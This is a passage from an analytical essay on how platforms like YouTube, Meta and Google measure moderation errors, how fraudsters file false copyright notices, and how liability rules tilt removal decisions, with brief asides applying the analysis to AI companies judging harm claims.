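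Other errors came from the information that rightsholders supply. YouTube does not ask them for an expiry date, so a claim can remain in place after the copyright has expired. To test this, Arnórsson and colleagues uploaded recordings of 630 early 20th-century compositions that were still protected in the EU. Some, such as Shostakovich's First Symphony, were already out of copyright in the United States. Of the claims on compositions in this second group, 49 per cent still applied in the United States. The researchers used the language model GPT-5 to determine each composition's US copyright status, and two other methods gave broadly similar classifications.

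The missed recordings mostly belonged to smaller labels. Content ID flagged about 94 per cent of recordings from the three major record companies and about 57 per cent of those from independent labels. Some of these misses are not errors by YouTube, because a small label may have decided that the income did not justify enforcing its rights. Others occurred because YouTube limits who can use the system.

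The audit's figure of 45 per cent is the chance that a video free of copyright problems receives a Content ID claim, not the share of Content ID's claims that are wrong. That share also depends on how common such videos are. Suppose that 1,000 uploads contain music, of which 900 use protected recordings and 100 use free ones. At the audit's rates, Content ID would make about 492 correct claims and 45 wrong ones, so about 8 per cent of its claims would be wrong. If only 10 of the 1,000 used free recordings, fewer than 1 per cent of its claims would be wrong.

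Classical music is also a hard case, since hundreds of musicians record the same notes. The rate for other free music could be much lower. If 8 per cent held across YouTube, the formula above would imply that only about one in 25 wronged uploaders disputes and wins.

### A laboratory test of outside review

Audits can count errors, but they reveal less about why platforms make them or what would reduce them. In *Using Experimental Evidence to Design Optimal Notice and Takedown Process*, Fiala and Husovec (2018) used a laboratory game to study two suspected causes: hosts remove too much because they can be liable for illegal material they leave up, and creators seldom complain when their lawful material is removed.

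In the game, one participant played the host and had to answer a yes-or-no question about a maze under a strict time limit. Another played the creator, who had longer to study the maze and bore the loss if the host got it wrong. Fiala and Husovec chose rules to reproduce the many wrongful removals and few challenges that occur on real platforms.

In an experiment reported in *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement*, Fiala and Husovec (2022) let creators take disputes to an outside body. The host was no longer liable to the copyright owner for that body's decisions, so leaving material up became less risky for the host. They found that outside review made hosts less likely to remove lawful material and creators more willing to complain.

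The same game ran with and without the reviewer, so this is useful evidence that liability and the cost of complaining affect errors. It is weaker evidence of how large the effect would be on a real platform. Anyone with enough time can find the right answer to a maze question, whereas two lawyers may disagree about fair use indefinitely. The participants also had no channel or livelihood to lose.

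The experiment also shows another way reversal rates can mislead. If outside review leads more wronged people to complain, the number of successful complaints can rise even while the platform makes fewer mistakes.

### Meta's two measures of the same mistakes

Meta checks random samples of its own removals, whether or not anyone appealed. Its results come in two forms that sound very different.

According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), users produced hundreds of billions of posts and other items on Facebook and Instagram in those three months. Meta removed less than 1 per cent of them, and wrongly removed less than 0.1 per cent. About one in ten removals was a mistake. Meta put its precision, the share of removals that were correct, at more than 90 per cent on Facebook and more than 87 per cent on Instagram.

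The two measures divide the same mistakes by different totals, either all posts or only those removed. If users post 100,000 items and Meta removes 900, including 90 by mistake, then it has wrongly removed 0.09 per cent of all posts but 10 per cent of those it took down. The first figure describes the risk to an average post. It is small mainly because most posts are harmless and unlikely to be removed, and it would halve if the number of posts doubled with no additional mistakes. The second figure is more useful to someone whose post has been removed.

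Even a small error rate produces a large number of wrongful actions on platforms this size. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, reports more than 36.5 million on Facebook and more than 16.2 million on Instagram in one quarter, or more than half a million a day combined.

To measure precision, people relabel a sample of removed items under Meta's policies. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that two people may judge the same item, with a third to break a tie, and that the company reports its results as a range to allow for sampling error. The method covers most but not all of Meta's enforcement. Because it takes Meta's rules as given, a post removed under an unreasonable rule counts as a correct removal if the rule was applied properly.

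Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put precision at around 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram by the middle of the year. Averages like these can obscure short-term increases in errors. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) disclosed that a software bug in late 2025 had briefly more than doubled the number of false positives.

TikTok, by contrast, publishes how many videos it restored. Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report* gives 204.5 million removals and 8.95 million reinstatements, or about 4.4 per cent of removals. That rate includes only the mistakes that a further review caught, so we cannot tell from it which company errs more often, even though it is less than half of Meta's error rate.

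A company can also improve its precision by enforcing less. Meta had earlier announced that its weekly enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by more than 75 per cent. Social Media Today pointed out that removing less content means fewer mistaken removals but also leaves more harmful content up. It found that Meta was taking much less action against bullying and harassment.

For harmful content that stays up, Meta reports prevalence, an estimate of how often users see posts that break a given rule. Violent and graphic content accounted for 0.20 to 0.21 per cent of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, up from 0.15 to 0.16 per cent at the end of 2025. Meta attributes the rise to real-world events. Prevalence is useful, but it does not show the false negative rate, which is the share of rule-breaking posts that Meta failed to remove. Because prevalence is based on views,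 one widely shared video can raise it more than a thousand that nobody watches.

These measurements also depend on who applies the labels. Prevalence rose in several categories, including nudity and violence, in the third quarter of 2025, and Meta attributed the rise largely to changes in how it trained and organised its reviewers.

### What a company would have to publish

Outsiders can know a company's error rate only if the company has people decide a random sample of its decisions again, including those nobody contested, and publishes the results. The new reviewers should not know the original outcome, or they may defer to it. The company should report wrongful action and wrongful inaction separately, because a single accuracy figure can hide a bias toward one side.

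Random re-review would also reveal q. If YouTube found by sampling that 100 million of its claims in 2025 were wrong, the 8.66 million successful disputes would imply that about 9 per cent of wronged uploaders had disputed and won. It could then see which groups of uploaders had not disputed wrong claims. But reviewers would first have to establish who owned the music in each sampled video, and YouTube often lacks the contracts that would settle this. In those cases, it would need to ask both sides for evidence even though neither had complained.

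False negatives take more checking to measure because they are rare among the posts a company leaves up. If one removal in ten is wrong, checking about 3,500 random removals is enough to estimate that rate to within one percentage point. If one post in 500 breaks a rule and is still up, estimating that rate with similar proportional accuracy takes about 190,000 posts. A company could check fewer posts by sampling more heavily from those its software flags as risky and then correcting for the oversampling, but it would have to explain its method.

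An AI company that ruled on harm claims would need to audit a sample of its rejections with particular care, since rejecting claims saves it money. That audit would miss people who were harmed but never filed. To find them, the company would have to check a random sample of its system's outputs or actions for harm, which could mean reading private conversations. Even this check would miss some cases, because a reviewer who reads, for example, an invented accusation against a solar contractor may have no reason to suspect that it is false.

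Companies could provide some of what outsiders need much more easily. YouTube could report claims that rightsholders admit were wrong separately from those that lapse unanswered. Meta could publish precision for each language and rule, with ranges, so that a good global average does not hide a poor result in a language such as Amharic. Any company could note when it changed its labelling instructions, so that readers do not mistake a new definition for a change in behaviour.

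Outsiders would still have to trust the company's reviewers unless independent researchers could check them, either by labelling part of the same random sample or by submitting test cases with known answers, as Arnórsson and colleagues did with music. Their audit relied on extra upload capacity that YouTube granted through its programme for researchers, so a company that wanted others to check its error rate would have to give them similar access.

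## False claims made for profit, rivalry or censorship

The wrong claims counted so far could all have been honest mistakes. A strategic false claim is one that the claimant knows is unfounded but files to make money, gain an advantage over a rival or suppress speech. Better matching software would not stop these claims, because the claimant is lying about who owns the work.

YouTube lists four common types of abuser of its copyright tools. The impersonator uses a false name, the backdater pretends to have made a work before its real author did, the competitor targets a rival's videos, and the reputation manager uses copyright to remove allegedly defamatory material. The list mixes methods with motives, and one claimant can fit several types.

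### Extortion

In January 2019 Christopher Brady of Omaha, Nebraska, sent YouTube copyright notices against two channels about the video game Minecraft, ObbyRaidz and Kenzo. According to YouTube's *Complaint for Violation of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* (2019), he used several false identities, claimed two videos on each channel as his own and supplied links to other copies as proof. YouTube removed the videos and gave both channels copyright strikes. Brady then wrote anonymously to ObbyRaidz, offering to withdraw the notices for $150 through PayPal or $75 in bitcoin. If ObbyRaidz refused, Brady threatened to file for a third strike, which would normally have ended the channel. He asked Kenzo for $300 through PayPal or $200 in bitcoin.

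YouTube learned of the fraud only when the two creators publicized it, and then restored the videos and removed the strikes. Other creators take similar complaints to their audiences. *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance* (2024) analysed 135 videos about copyright enforcement on YouTube, in which creators criticized false claims that ignored fair use or were made for ulterior motives.

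That summer Brady filed four notices against a third channel, Cxlvxn, apparently after an argument online. The channel's owner sent a counter-notification on 4 July, which disclosed the owner's home address to Brady. Six days later the owner reported that someone had made a hoax emergency call to send armed police there, known as swatting. YouTube inferred from the timing that Brady was responsible.

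YouTube traced at least 15 online identities to Brady and sued him in August 2019. He settled within two months, agreeing to pay $25,000 and stop sending such notices, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Settles Lawsuit With Alleged DMCA Extortion Scammer for $25,000*. He publicly apologized and admitted sending dozens of false notices, but did not mention the hoax call. YouTube planned to donate the money to a nonprofit, and it is unclear whether the channels received anything.

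### Diverted income

An extortionist has to contact the victim. Content ID allowed a quieter fraud, because it pays advertising income to whoever claims a recording.

Jose Teran and Webster Batista set up a company, MediaMuv, to claim Latin music that was not yet earning money on YouTube. MediaMuv had no direct access to Content ID, so it worked through a trusted third party that did, as TorrentFreak's *YouTube Copyright ID Scammers Must Pay Artists $3.3m Restitution* explains. They falsely claimed more than 50,000 songs and received about $23.4 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Arizona, in *MediaMuv L.L.C. Principal Guilty of Stealing Millions in Music Royalties* (2023). Both pleaded guilty, and a federal court sentenced Teran to 70 months in prison and Batista to 46.

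About 800 artists came forward, and the court ordered the men to pay them $3,365,352.85, roughly 14 per cent of what the fraud had brought in. Some of the other victims may never have learned that anyone had claimed their songs. Content ID lets the person who uploaded a video dispute a claim on it, but in this fraud the person losing money was often the song's real owner, who had not uploaded the video. A fan who had posted the song without permission had little reason to object that the wrong company was collecting the income.

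In a court filing, YouTube (2022) accused another company, Pirate Monitor, of trying to get into Content ID by uploading hundreds of videos under false pretences and then sending notices claiming that the same videos infringed its rights. YouTube was defending itself against a lawsuit over who may use Content ID, so it had an interest in showing that applicants could not be trusted.

### Removing a rival's pages

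The largest documented scheme targeted T-shirt shops. Google sued two men believed to live in Vietnam, Nguyen Van Duc and Pham Van Thien, whom it linked to websites selling printed shirts. Google's *Complaint* (2023) alleges that they used at least 65 accounts to submit fraudulent requests to remove more than 117,000 web addresses from its search results. Google suspected that requests against another half a million addresses were also fraudulent.

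The men used false names throughout and posed as representatives of Amazon, Taylor Swift and the Philadelphia Eagles. In one notice they claimed to act for Elon Musk and objected to a shirt that read "Pharmacy Technician". They sometimes typed "TESTTT" or "this is funny game" in the company name field. A YouTube account that Google connected to Nguyen posted a video explaining how to reach the top of the search results with fake complaints.

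Google nevertheless removed a significant number of the pages. It processes millions of requests a year using software and human review, and a host that ignores a properly completed notice can lose its safe harbour. One retailer, which spent tens of millions of dollars a year on Google advertising, faced notices against more than 35,000 of its web addresses between August and December 2022. The retailer lost over $5 million in revenue, much of it from the holiday season, and Google lost between $2 million and $3 million.

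Google served the court papers by email and text message, and the men never responded. In September 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California therefore gave Google a default judgment in *Google LLC v. Nguyen et al* (2024), banning both men from sending false notices and opening Google accounts. Google had first sought damages but later asked only for the ban. TorrentFreak's *Google Wins Lawsuit Against Scammers Who ‘Weaponized’ DMCA Takedowns* predicted that the ruling would have little effect on other scammers.

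### Suppressing criticism

On 25 March 2026 Press Gazette, a British publication about the news industry, reported that the marketing company Clickout Media had bought news websites and used their good standing with Google to promote online casinos. Within five days the article had disappeared from Google's search results. Ponsford (2026), in *Press Gazette exposé of parasite SEO firm removed from Google results*, found that an unnamed sender other than The Verge had accused Press Gazette of copying a 2024 Verge article word for word. Google restored the page soon after Press Gazette asked it for comment.

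Google removed a second Press Gazette article about Clickout Media from its search results in June. Ponsford (2026) reported in *Spurious copyright claim sees second Press Gazette story removed from Google search* that an entity calling itself DRF Corp had claimed the article copied a Reddit post about casinos, although it was about AI-generated reporters on football websites. Google restored the article by 2 July. It did not notify the publisher in either case, and nobody has publicly identified who was behind the notices.

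In *US copyright law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world*, Waugh (2026) counted more than 10,000 requests from DRF and found freelancers offering to file takedown notices for as little as 20 euros each.

Anyone who opened both pages could have seen that DRF's claim was false. Backdating is harder to catch because the two texts match. In 2023 people copied articles about Russia from the investigative website Byline Times, posted them elsewhere under earlier dates and accused Byline Times of infringement. Tax Policy Associates' *The invisible campaign to censor the internet* (2024) describes similar notices against its critical article about the company Mogul Press. One came from an "LMG Media Group" in the United Arab Emirates and another from a "Lamar Media Corporation" in the United States. Tax Policy Associates believes that neither exists.

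False claims have also targeted political reporting. *Whitewashing the web* (Mallia, 2025) reports that bogus complaints in Malta targeted articles about a major corruption scandal. Nicaraguan media received copyright notices for publishing speeches by President Daniel Ortega.

A false notice can succeed as censorship even if the target eventually wins, because news loses readers quickly. After a counter-notification, the page normally stays down for another 10 to 14 business days. Pedro Dias, who used to work on search quality at Google, wrote in a LinkedIn post quoted by Search Engine Roundtable that several notices against the same page can extend the wait to a couple of months.

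### How often people file false claims

YouTube is unusual in publishing a rate of abuse. Its reviewers class a request as abuse if they judge that the sender probably made a false ownership claim on purpose. They class it as invalid if, for example, the sender confused copyright with trademark or left out required details. The figures below cover July to December 2023. The small remainder consists of a few unclassified cases and the requests refused because of copyright exceptions.

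| Removal tool | Who can use it | Abuse | Invalid | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public web form | Anyone | 6.17% | 6.48% | 86.30% |
| Copyright Match Tool | Eligible channels | 0.96% | 4.04% | 94.93% |
| Enterprise Webform | Selected rightsholders | 0.00% | 1.34% | 98.60% |

In 2025, the rate of attempted abuse on YouTube's public web form was still more than ten times the rate across its other removal tools combined, and reviewers again judged more than 6 per cent of web-form requests likely false. That share had been 8.6 per cent in the first half of 2021, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals*.

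Uploaders appealed 9.9 per cent of web-form removals in 2025, filing about 267,000 counter-notifications, so YouTube must have removed about 2.7 million videos through the form. If the share of requests that led to removal was the same as in 2023, abusive requests targeted roughly 190,000 videos in 2025.

These are only the attempts YouTube caught. A lie that deceived the reviewers would appear in the "removed" column, as Brady's notices against ObbyRaidz and Kenzo did at first. Reviewers may also have mistaken some honest claimants for liars. The gap between the tools suggests that people who could lose their access lie less often, or get caught less often. It does not show what would happen if YouTube opened the restricted tools to everyone, since YouTube chose their users partly for being trustworthy.

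Google does not publish a comparable rate for its search engine. TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”* reports that Google received removal requests for more than five billion addresses in 2025 and took no action on about 3 per cent of them. That 3 per cent includes honest errors and leaves out fraudulent requests that succeeded. Google says that the vast majority of its removals come from senders with a record of valid requests. This is plausible, since one company that works for book publishers sent 3.2 billion of the 2025 total. But if even one request in 10,000 were fraudulent, Google would have received about half a million fraudulent requests that year.

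### The penalty for a knowing lie

Under section 512(f) of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" in a notice that material infringes copyright is liable for damages and legal costs. The person whose material was taken down can sue, and so can a host that relied on the false notice. Both YouTube and Google have sued under this section, which also covers lies in counter-notifications.

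Most cases depend on what "knowingly" means. In *Rossi v. Motion Picture Association of America* (2004), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, decided that a copyright owner needs only a sincere belief that the material infringes, even if that belief is unreasonable. Congress had required a "good faith belief", which courts traditionally judge by what the person actually believed, and had penalized only knowing misrepresentation, which excludes careless mistakes.

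In *Lenz v. Universal Music* (2015), the same court ruled that copyright owners must consider fair use before they send a notice. Universal had sent YouTube a notice against Stephanie Lenz's short home video of her toddler dancing to a Prince song. But the court kept the sincerity test and did not require a searching or intensive analysis. The law professor Eric Goldman wrote at the time that a sender could probably escape liability by testifying, "I thought about it and decided it probably didn't apply."

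*Shaffer v. Kavarnos* (2025) was a dispute between two YouTubers in New York. Kavarnos had twice sent takedown notices against videos by Shaffer that contained between six and 30 seconds of Kavarnos's material. Most such suits fail long before trial, but this one went to trial, and Shaffer lost. The judge called it a close case and found neither party fully credible. Shaffer pointed to a public statement in which Kavarnos promised to strike any video that used any amount of her material, but the judge gave it no weight because Kavarnos had made it a year after the notices. There was also evidence that Kavarnos had searched Google for "fair use". Eric Goldman's blog post *In 512(f), the "F" Stands for "Futility"* argues that *Lenz* helps victims very little as long as *Rossi* stands.

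The newest ruling concerns Channel 781, a group of volunteer journalists in Waltham, Massachusetts. The group posted excerpts from recordings of city meetings made by the local public-access television station, Waltham Community Access Corporation. In September 2023 the station sent three notices against 15 of the clips, and YouTube disabled the whole channel days before a local election. The videos stayed down for two months.

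Channel 781 sued, but in August 2026 a federal judge ruled for the station. Eric Goldman's blog post *A 512(f) Case Survived a Motion to Dismiss* quotes the reasoning. The employee responsible had read an email about fair use, watched a YouTube video on the subject and targeted only clips that reproduced the recordings without editing or commentary, which was enough to show that he sincerely believed the clips were not fair use. Channel 781 argued that the station wanted to censor it, but the judge held that this motive would be irrelevant even if true.

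EFF, which represents Channel 781, plans to appeal. It points out that the employee overlooked relevant facts, such as how little of each recording the clips used, and that the judge accepted his belief even while noting that a court might reach "the opposite conclusion" about fair use. EFF thinks the duty to consider fair use risks becoming a formality. The uploader loses the video immediately and must then prove what the claimant believed.

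There are good reasons for the sincerity test besides the wording of the law. Judges themselves disagree about fair use, so under a reasonableness test a photographer without a lawyer could have to pay damages for guessing wrong. That test would threaten uploaders too, since the same section governs their counter-notifications. Some courts have begun to treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, and two recent rulings went against the uploaders' side. In a California case this year, a judge allowed a suit against a lawyer who had allegedly filed counter-notifications for 17 videos without watching them. In Florida in 2025, a judge ruled against a bookseller who had relied on his suppliers' assurances that his copies were legitimate. In his blog post *Does 512(f) Apply Differently to Counternotices Compared to Takedown Notices?*, Goldman asks whether courts are judging uploaders more strictly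 than copyright owners who send automated notices without looking at the works.

A reasonableness test would matter mainly in disputes like Waltham's, where the claimant owns the recording but exaggerates its rights. It would make little difference to Brady or the T-shirt sellers, who could not have believed their own claims. In their cases, the difficulty is finding the sender and collecting money.

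Victims who win usually do so by default judgment. In one such case this year, a federal court in Arizona awarded $501,000 over the removal of a lucrative island in the video game Fortnite. In another, a New York magistrate judge recommended about $19,000 for a record label that had asked for about $120,000. Only $360.63 of that was lost streaming income, and most of the rest was lawyers' fees. Victims of false notices have to prove their losses, while copyright owners can receive fixed statutory damages without doing so (EFF, 2019).

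### When a false claim pays

A claimant who cares only about money will file a false claim if

p × B > c + s × F

Here p is the chance that the platform acts on the claim, B is the claimant's gain if it does, c is the cost of filing, s is the chance of a sanction and F is the size of that sanction.

Suppose a T-shirt seller can pay a freelancer $20 to file a false notice against a rival's page. The search engine acts on half of such notices, and each success brings the seller $200 in extra sales. One notice in a thousand leads to a $25,000 penalty. On average, a false notice brings in 0.5 × $200 = $100 and costs $20 + 0.001 × $25,000 = $45, so the seller makes a profit of $55.

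Each countermeasure changes a different part of the calculation. The third column shows the point at which the hypothetical seller would stop making false claims if nothing else changed.

| Countermeasure | Main effect | Lying stops paying when | Whom it shuts out or harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the evidence before acting | Lowers p | p falls below 22.5% | Honest claimants with poor records |
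| Restricted access | Lowers p for outsiders | Outsiders cannot file | Small rightsholders |
| Warning the target and restoring pages quickly | Lowers B | B falls below $90 | Owners whose infringers get pages back sooner |
| Filing fee | Raises c | c rises above $75 | People with small losses |
| Identity checks | Raises s | s rises above 0.32% | People without papers, or who need anonymity |
| Larger penalties | Raises F | F rises above $80,000 | Honest claimants afraid of a costly mistake |
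| Deposit, forfeited if the claim proves false | Adds a sanction the platform already holds | The deposit exceeds $110, if liars lose it half the time | Claimants short of cash |

Larger penalties look like a weak deterrent because the chance of having to pay them is low. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of a sanction, the penalty would have to be $80,000 to deter the seller, but raising the chance to about one in 300 would work just as well. Identity checks help raise that chance, and they also make other rules enforceable. Courtney Radsch, who studies attacks on journalists, suggests limiting how many claims a person can file at once. Without identity checks, such a limit would not have stopped Nguyen and Pham, because they could have opened another account.

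With a deposit, the platform doesn't have to find the liar, because it already has the money. But an honest photographer with 40 stolen pictures would have to tie up more than $4,400, which a film studio would barely notice. If the platform sometimes rejects valid claims, she could also lose part of that money without having lied. A fee also burdens honest claimants with little money, though less than a deposit does.

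Restricting who can file claims stops working when someone with access lets others use it, as MediaMuv's trusted intermediary did. An operator can instead let anyone file but act quickly only for claimants with a good record. This avoids shutting out genuine owners, and claimants with a good record risk losing the faster handling if they file false claims.

These measures work best against people who file in bulk. Dias described to Press Gazette an attacker who sends 1,000 automated claims and profits if ten succeed. If each success brought in $200, a claim would be worth $2 on average, and a fee of a few dollars would make the scheme unprofitable. Someone trying to hide a damaging article needs only one claim and may value it far more highly. If hiding the article were worth $10,000, a false claim with a two per cent chance of success would still be worth sending, even if the sender always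 lost a $110 deposit. Only checking claims before removal, or restoring the page within hours, would do much to protect a newspaper.

An AI company would face false injury claims from people seeking compensation and false complaints from people seeking to suppress a chatbot's answers. A company that saves money by rejecting compensation claims may be too quick to see fraud and may demand proof that honest claimants cannot supply. Granting a request to suppress an answer, however, costs the company almost nothing. A contractor with a real record of cheating customers could therefore tell the company that the accusations are invented and have them removed, and people who relied on the chatbot would never know that anyone had complained. Systems for removing intimate images face a similar risk.

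## How liability and market power tilt decisions

A host that could lose its safe harbour, as Google could when the T-shirt sellers sent their false notices, has reason to act on a notice it doesn't believe if it thinks ignoring the notice would cost more than obeying it.

### The removal threshold

Suppose that someone tells a host that a post is illegal, and that p is the chance that the claim is valid. If the host removes a lawful post, it loses an amount a. If it leaves an illegal post up, it loses b. Removing the post therefore costs the host (1 − p) × a on average, and leaving it up costs p × b. Removal is cheaper when

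p > a / (a + b)

If both mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50 per cent, which matches the "more probable than not" standard in ordinary civil cases. Criminal courts demand far more certainty because convicting an innocent person is the worse mistake. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on Kaplan's "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process" present the argument that verdicts should weigh the harm from each mistake, and the objection that jurors should simply seek the truth. A company has reason to consider only the harm to itself, while a court, at least in principle, considers the harm to everyone.

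Suppose, with invented numbers, that a video site receives a notice saying that a cooking video uses a song without permission. If the notice is wrong, removing the video costs the site $3 in advertising and customer support. If the notice is right and the site ignores it, there is a one-in-100 chance of a lawsuit that costs $30,000, an expected loss of $300. Removing the video is therefore cheaper on average whenever the chance that the notice is valid exceeds 3 ÷ 303, or about 1 per cent. Even if the site's staff think that chance is only 5 per cent, removing the video costs $2.85 on average and leaving it up costs $15.

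The uploader may lose much more than $3. If she lost $200 and the site had to bear that loss too, the threshold would rise to 203 ÷ 503, or about 40 per cent. Some losses never lead to a dispute. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Empirical Evidence of Over-Removal by Internet Companies Under Intermediary Liability Laws* (2015), a running list of studies, includes a study of nearly 10,000 Twitter accounts whose owners posted 3.2 per cent fewer tweets after a copyright takedown request.

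A low value of a also discourages the site from checking notices. The site can always remove the video at a cost of no more than $3, so a review that costs more than that is not worth paying for. This may help explain why YouTube lets the record label decide even a dispute as simple as the cellist's.

### What the copyright safe harbour rewards

Under the American safe harbour, hosts generally face a greater financial risk from leaving up infringing material than from removing lawful material. A host that loses its protection may owe $750 to $30,000 for each work if a court holds it liable, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers*, 2026). A host that removes lawful material rarely pays anything. Fiala and Husovec attribute this to disclaimers and the cost of suing,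 and Van Loo adds that courts defer to platforms' internal rules for users.

Field tests suggest that hosts respond as the formula predicts. In a 2004 test that Fiala and Husovec describe, a researcher named Nas posted an 1871 text by Multatuli, one of the best-known Dutch authors, and complained to ten Dutch providers in the name of an invented rights owner. Seven removed or blocked the text, although the website said it was in the public domain. Ten providers are too few to give a reliable rate, but the case was easy to decide.

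Urban and colleagues read a larger sample of requests to remove links from Google's image search. About 70 per cent of the requests raised questions about their validity, and Google removed 58.8 per cent of the links. If the questionable requests contained a typical number of links, Google must have removed at least two-fifths of the links in them. Some of those removals may have been justified despite the flaws in the requests. In a study by Erickson and Kretschmer, the removal rate for parodies followed rightsholders' requests and did not respond to changes in parody law.

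The maze game gives cleaner evidence because the experimenters knew the right answers. Each time a player acting as host wrongly left material up, the host's risk of losing all the earnings from a set of five rounds rose by ten percentage points, while wrongful removal carried no such risk. Half the mazes called for removal, yet experienced hosts got 42 per cent of their first decisions wrong, and 72 per cent of those errors were wrongful removals. Hosts' errors became more frequent and more one-sided with practice. In the version with an outside reviewer, hosts who lost the review had to compensate the creator. Errors then split almost evenly between the two directions, though hosts' own accuracy improved only on the easier mazes.

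If liability drives removals, hosts should remove less when liability shrinks, and a change in American law may soon show whether they do. In March 2026 the Supreme Court threw out a $1 billion verdict against Cox, an internet provider that had kept serving customers whom music companies repeatedly accused of piracy. The Court held that a provider contributes to its users' infringement only if it induces the infringement or tailors its service to infringement. Justice Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but warned that internet providers now have little reason to follow the safe harbour's steps. If the ruling cut the invented video site's expected loss from $300 to 30 cents, its threshold would rise from 1 per cent to about 91 per cent, and it would leave up most doubtful material, including much that was pirated.

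Hosts may not gain that much freedom. Cox only carries traffic. In *Getting Online Copyright Right*, Cotropia and Gibson (2026) consider it unsettled whether a site such as YouTube would be liable for ignoring a notice about a specific video. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Cox's Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners* did not think the ruling was a "get-out-of-jail-free card" for platforms that ignore notices. A separate doctrine makes a company liable if it profits directly from infringement it could stop. Cox avoided liability under that doctrine because it charged a flat monthly fee, but a site that sells advertising on each video might not.

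### Europe's attempt to correct the tilt

The European Union increased platforms' liability for leaving infringing material up, but also tried to stop them from blocking lawful material. Article 17 of its 2019 copyright directive covers services that profit from organising and promoting large amounts of copyright material that users upload. It excludes non-profit encyclopedias and online marketplaces. The law treats a covered platform as communicating its users' uploads to the public itself, so the platform needs the rightsholders' permission. Without permission, the platform is liable unless it has made its "best efforts" to get permission, removes material promptly after a notice, and makes its best efforts to keep works that rightsholders have identified off the service.

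That alone would push platforms to block too much, so Article 17 also requires that cooperation between platforms and rightsholders not keep lawful uploads off the service. Users have a right to post quotations, criticism, reviews, caricatures, parodies and pastiches. If a platform blocks an upload, the user must be able to complain, a person must review the complaint without undue delay, and the rightsholder must justify its request.

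In May 2019, Poland asked the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, to annul the blocking duties. It argued that platforms could comply only by filtering uploads automatically, and that filters would block lawful speech before anyone saw it. The court accepted much of this argument in *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022). At the hearing, neither the EU institutions nor the governments supporting them could name an alternative to automatic tools. The court held that Article 17 limits freedom of expression and that the EU legislature was responsible for the limitation, even though private companies run the filters.

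It nevertheless upheld the article because of the safeguards. Platforms only have to make their best efforts to block infringing works, but the ban on blocking lawful uploads "prescribes a specific result to be achieved". The judges added that a filter that cannot adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful material would violate freedom of expression. The law also cannot require platforms to block an upload if they would have to assess it independently to find it unlawful. A filter could presumably block a complete copy of a film, while a parody that borrows a minute of it should stay up until a rightsholder makes a reasoned case against it. Poland had proposed a milder system of licences and removal after notice, but the court thought this would protect copyright less effectively.

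The judgment in effect requires near-certainty before a filter blocks anything. Such a strict rule has little effect on companies unless people enforce it often or the penalties are large. Suppose the invented video site had to pay $200 to the uploader of each lawful video it blocked, but only one wronged uploader in 50 claimed the money. That would add an average of $4 to a, and the threshold would rise from 1 per cent to only 2.3 per cent.

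National governments have done little to strengthen it. COMMUNIA's *The Post-DSM Copyright Report* (2026) found that most member states merely repeat the ban on blocking lawful uploads and leave open how platforms should balance it against their other duties. *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance* cites research suggesting that copyright removals on YouTube increased after the directive passed. This could mean that YouTube caught more infringement, blocked more lawful videos, or both. EFF regretted that the court had not banned upload filters altogether. The directive is now under review, and in May 2026 the European Commission invited evidence on how it has worked (*Commission seeks views for the review of EU copyright rules*, 2026).

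### When the company judges a claim against itself

A company that judges a claim for compensation against itself faces the opposite temptation. Paying costs it the award. Refusing costs it only the chance that the claimant sues, multiplied by the company's expected loss in that lawsuit, including lawyers' fees. On money alone, it will refuse when

award > chance of a lawsuit × expected loss in the lawsuit

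Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a chatbot's false accusations cost a solar contractor $20,000 in lost business. The company estimates a 5 per cent chance that he will sue and an expected loss of $60,000 if he does. Refusing to compensate him would therefore cost it $3,000 on average, $17,000 less than paying in full. It might offer him up to $3,000 to drop the matter. Paying in full would be cheaper only if the chance of a lawsuit exceeded one in three.

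The company would refuse even if it were certain that the contractor was right. A copyright host loses little by removing an infringing video, so better information makes its decisions more accurate. But the AI company has to pay the full award even when the claim is valid, so better information helps the contractor only if it makes a lawsuit more likely or more expensive for the company. The company may prefer not to investigate, because an internal finding that its chatbot was at fault could help the contractor in court. A contract clause that sends disputes to private arbitration could further reduce the expected cost of refusing.

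This is an inference from costs, not from evidence of how AI companies decide claims. The nearest evidence comes from platforms whose own money or product was at stake. eBay sellers complained of hidden deadlines when they tried to recover fees from eBay. Google removes many links after copyright notices, but it disputes many requests under the EU's "right to be forgotten", which lets people ask search engines to delist certain results about themselves. Fiala and Husovec suggest that Google resists these requests because deletions make its search results less complete. This fits the idea that companies resist claims that hurt their own business, but Google may also have been right to contest many of them.

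Other pressures could make refusal more expensive. The most reliable is probably the risk of losing repeat customers. Suppose a subscriber who brings in $240 of profit a year asks for a $40 refund, and refusing makes her 25 percentage points more likely to cancel. Refusing would cost the company $60 on average, so it should pay the refund. Van Loo has argued that, with the right competitive pressure, some large companies' internal procedures give people a voice, a quick answer and often a better outcome than the law would provide.

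Reputation can have a similar effect if the case is likely to reach the press. A regulator can fine a company for ignoring complaints or require it to investigate them, as Congress did with card issuers in 1974. The effect of insurance is less predictable. A company whose insurer pays the award has less reason to refuse a claim, but the insurer may refuse it to protect its own money. The insurer could also raise premiums for companies that harm people often, which would at least reward prevention.

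These pressures protect subscribers better than they protect people who don't use the product. The solar contractor may never have used the chatbot that accused him, in which case he can't threaten to cancel. His case may also be too ordinary to interest a reporter.

### Who can make a decision expensive

Platforms' disputes offer a good deal of evidence about what happens when one party can hurt the company and the other can't.

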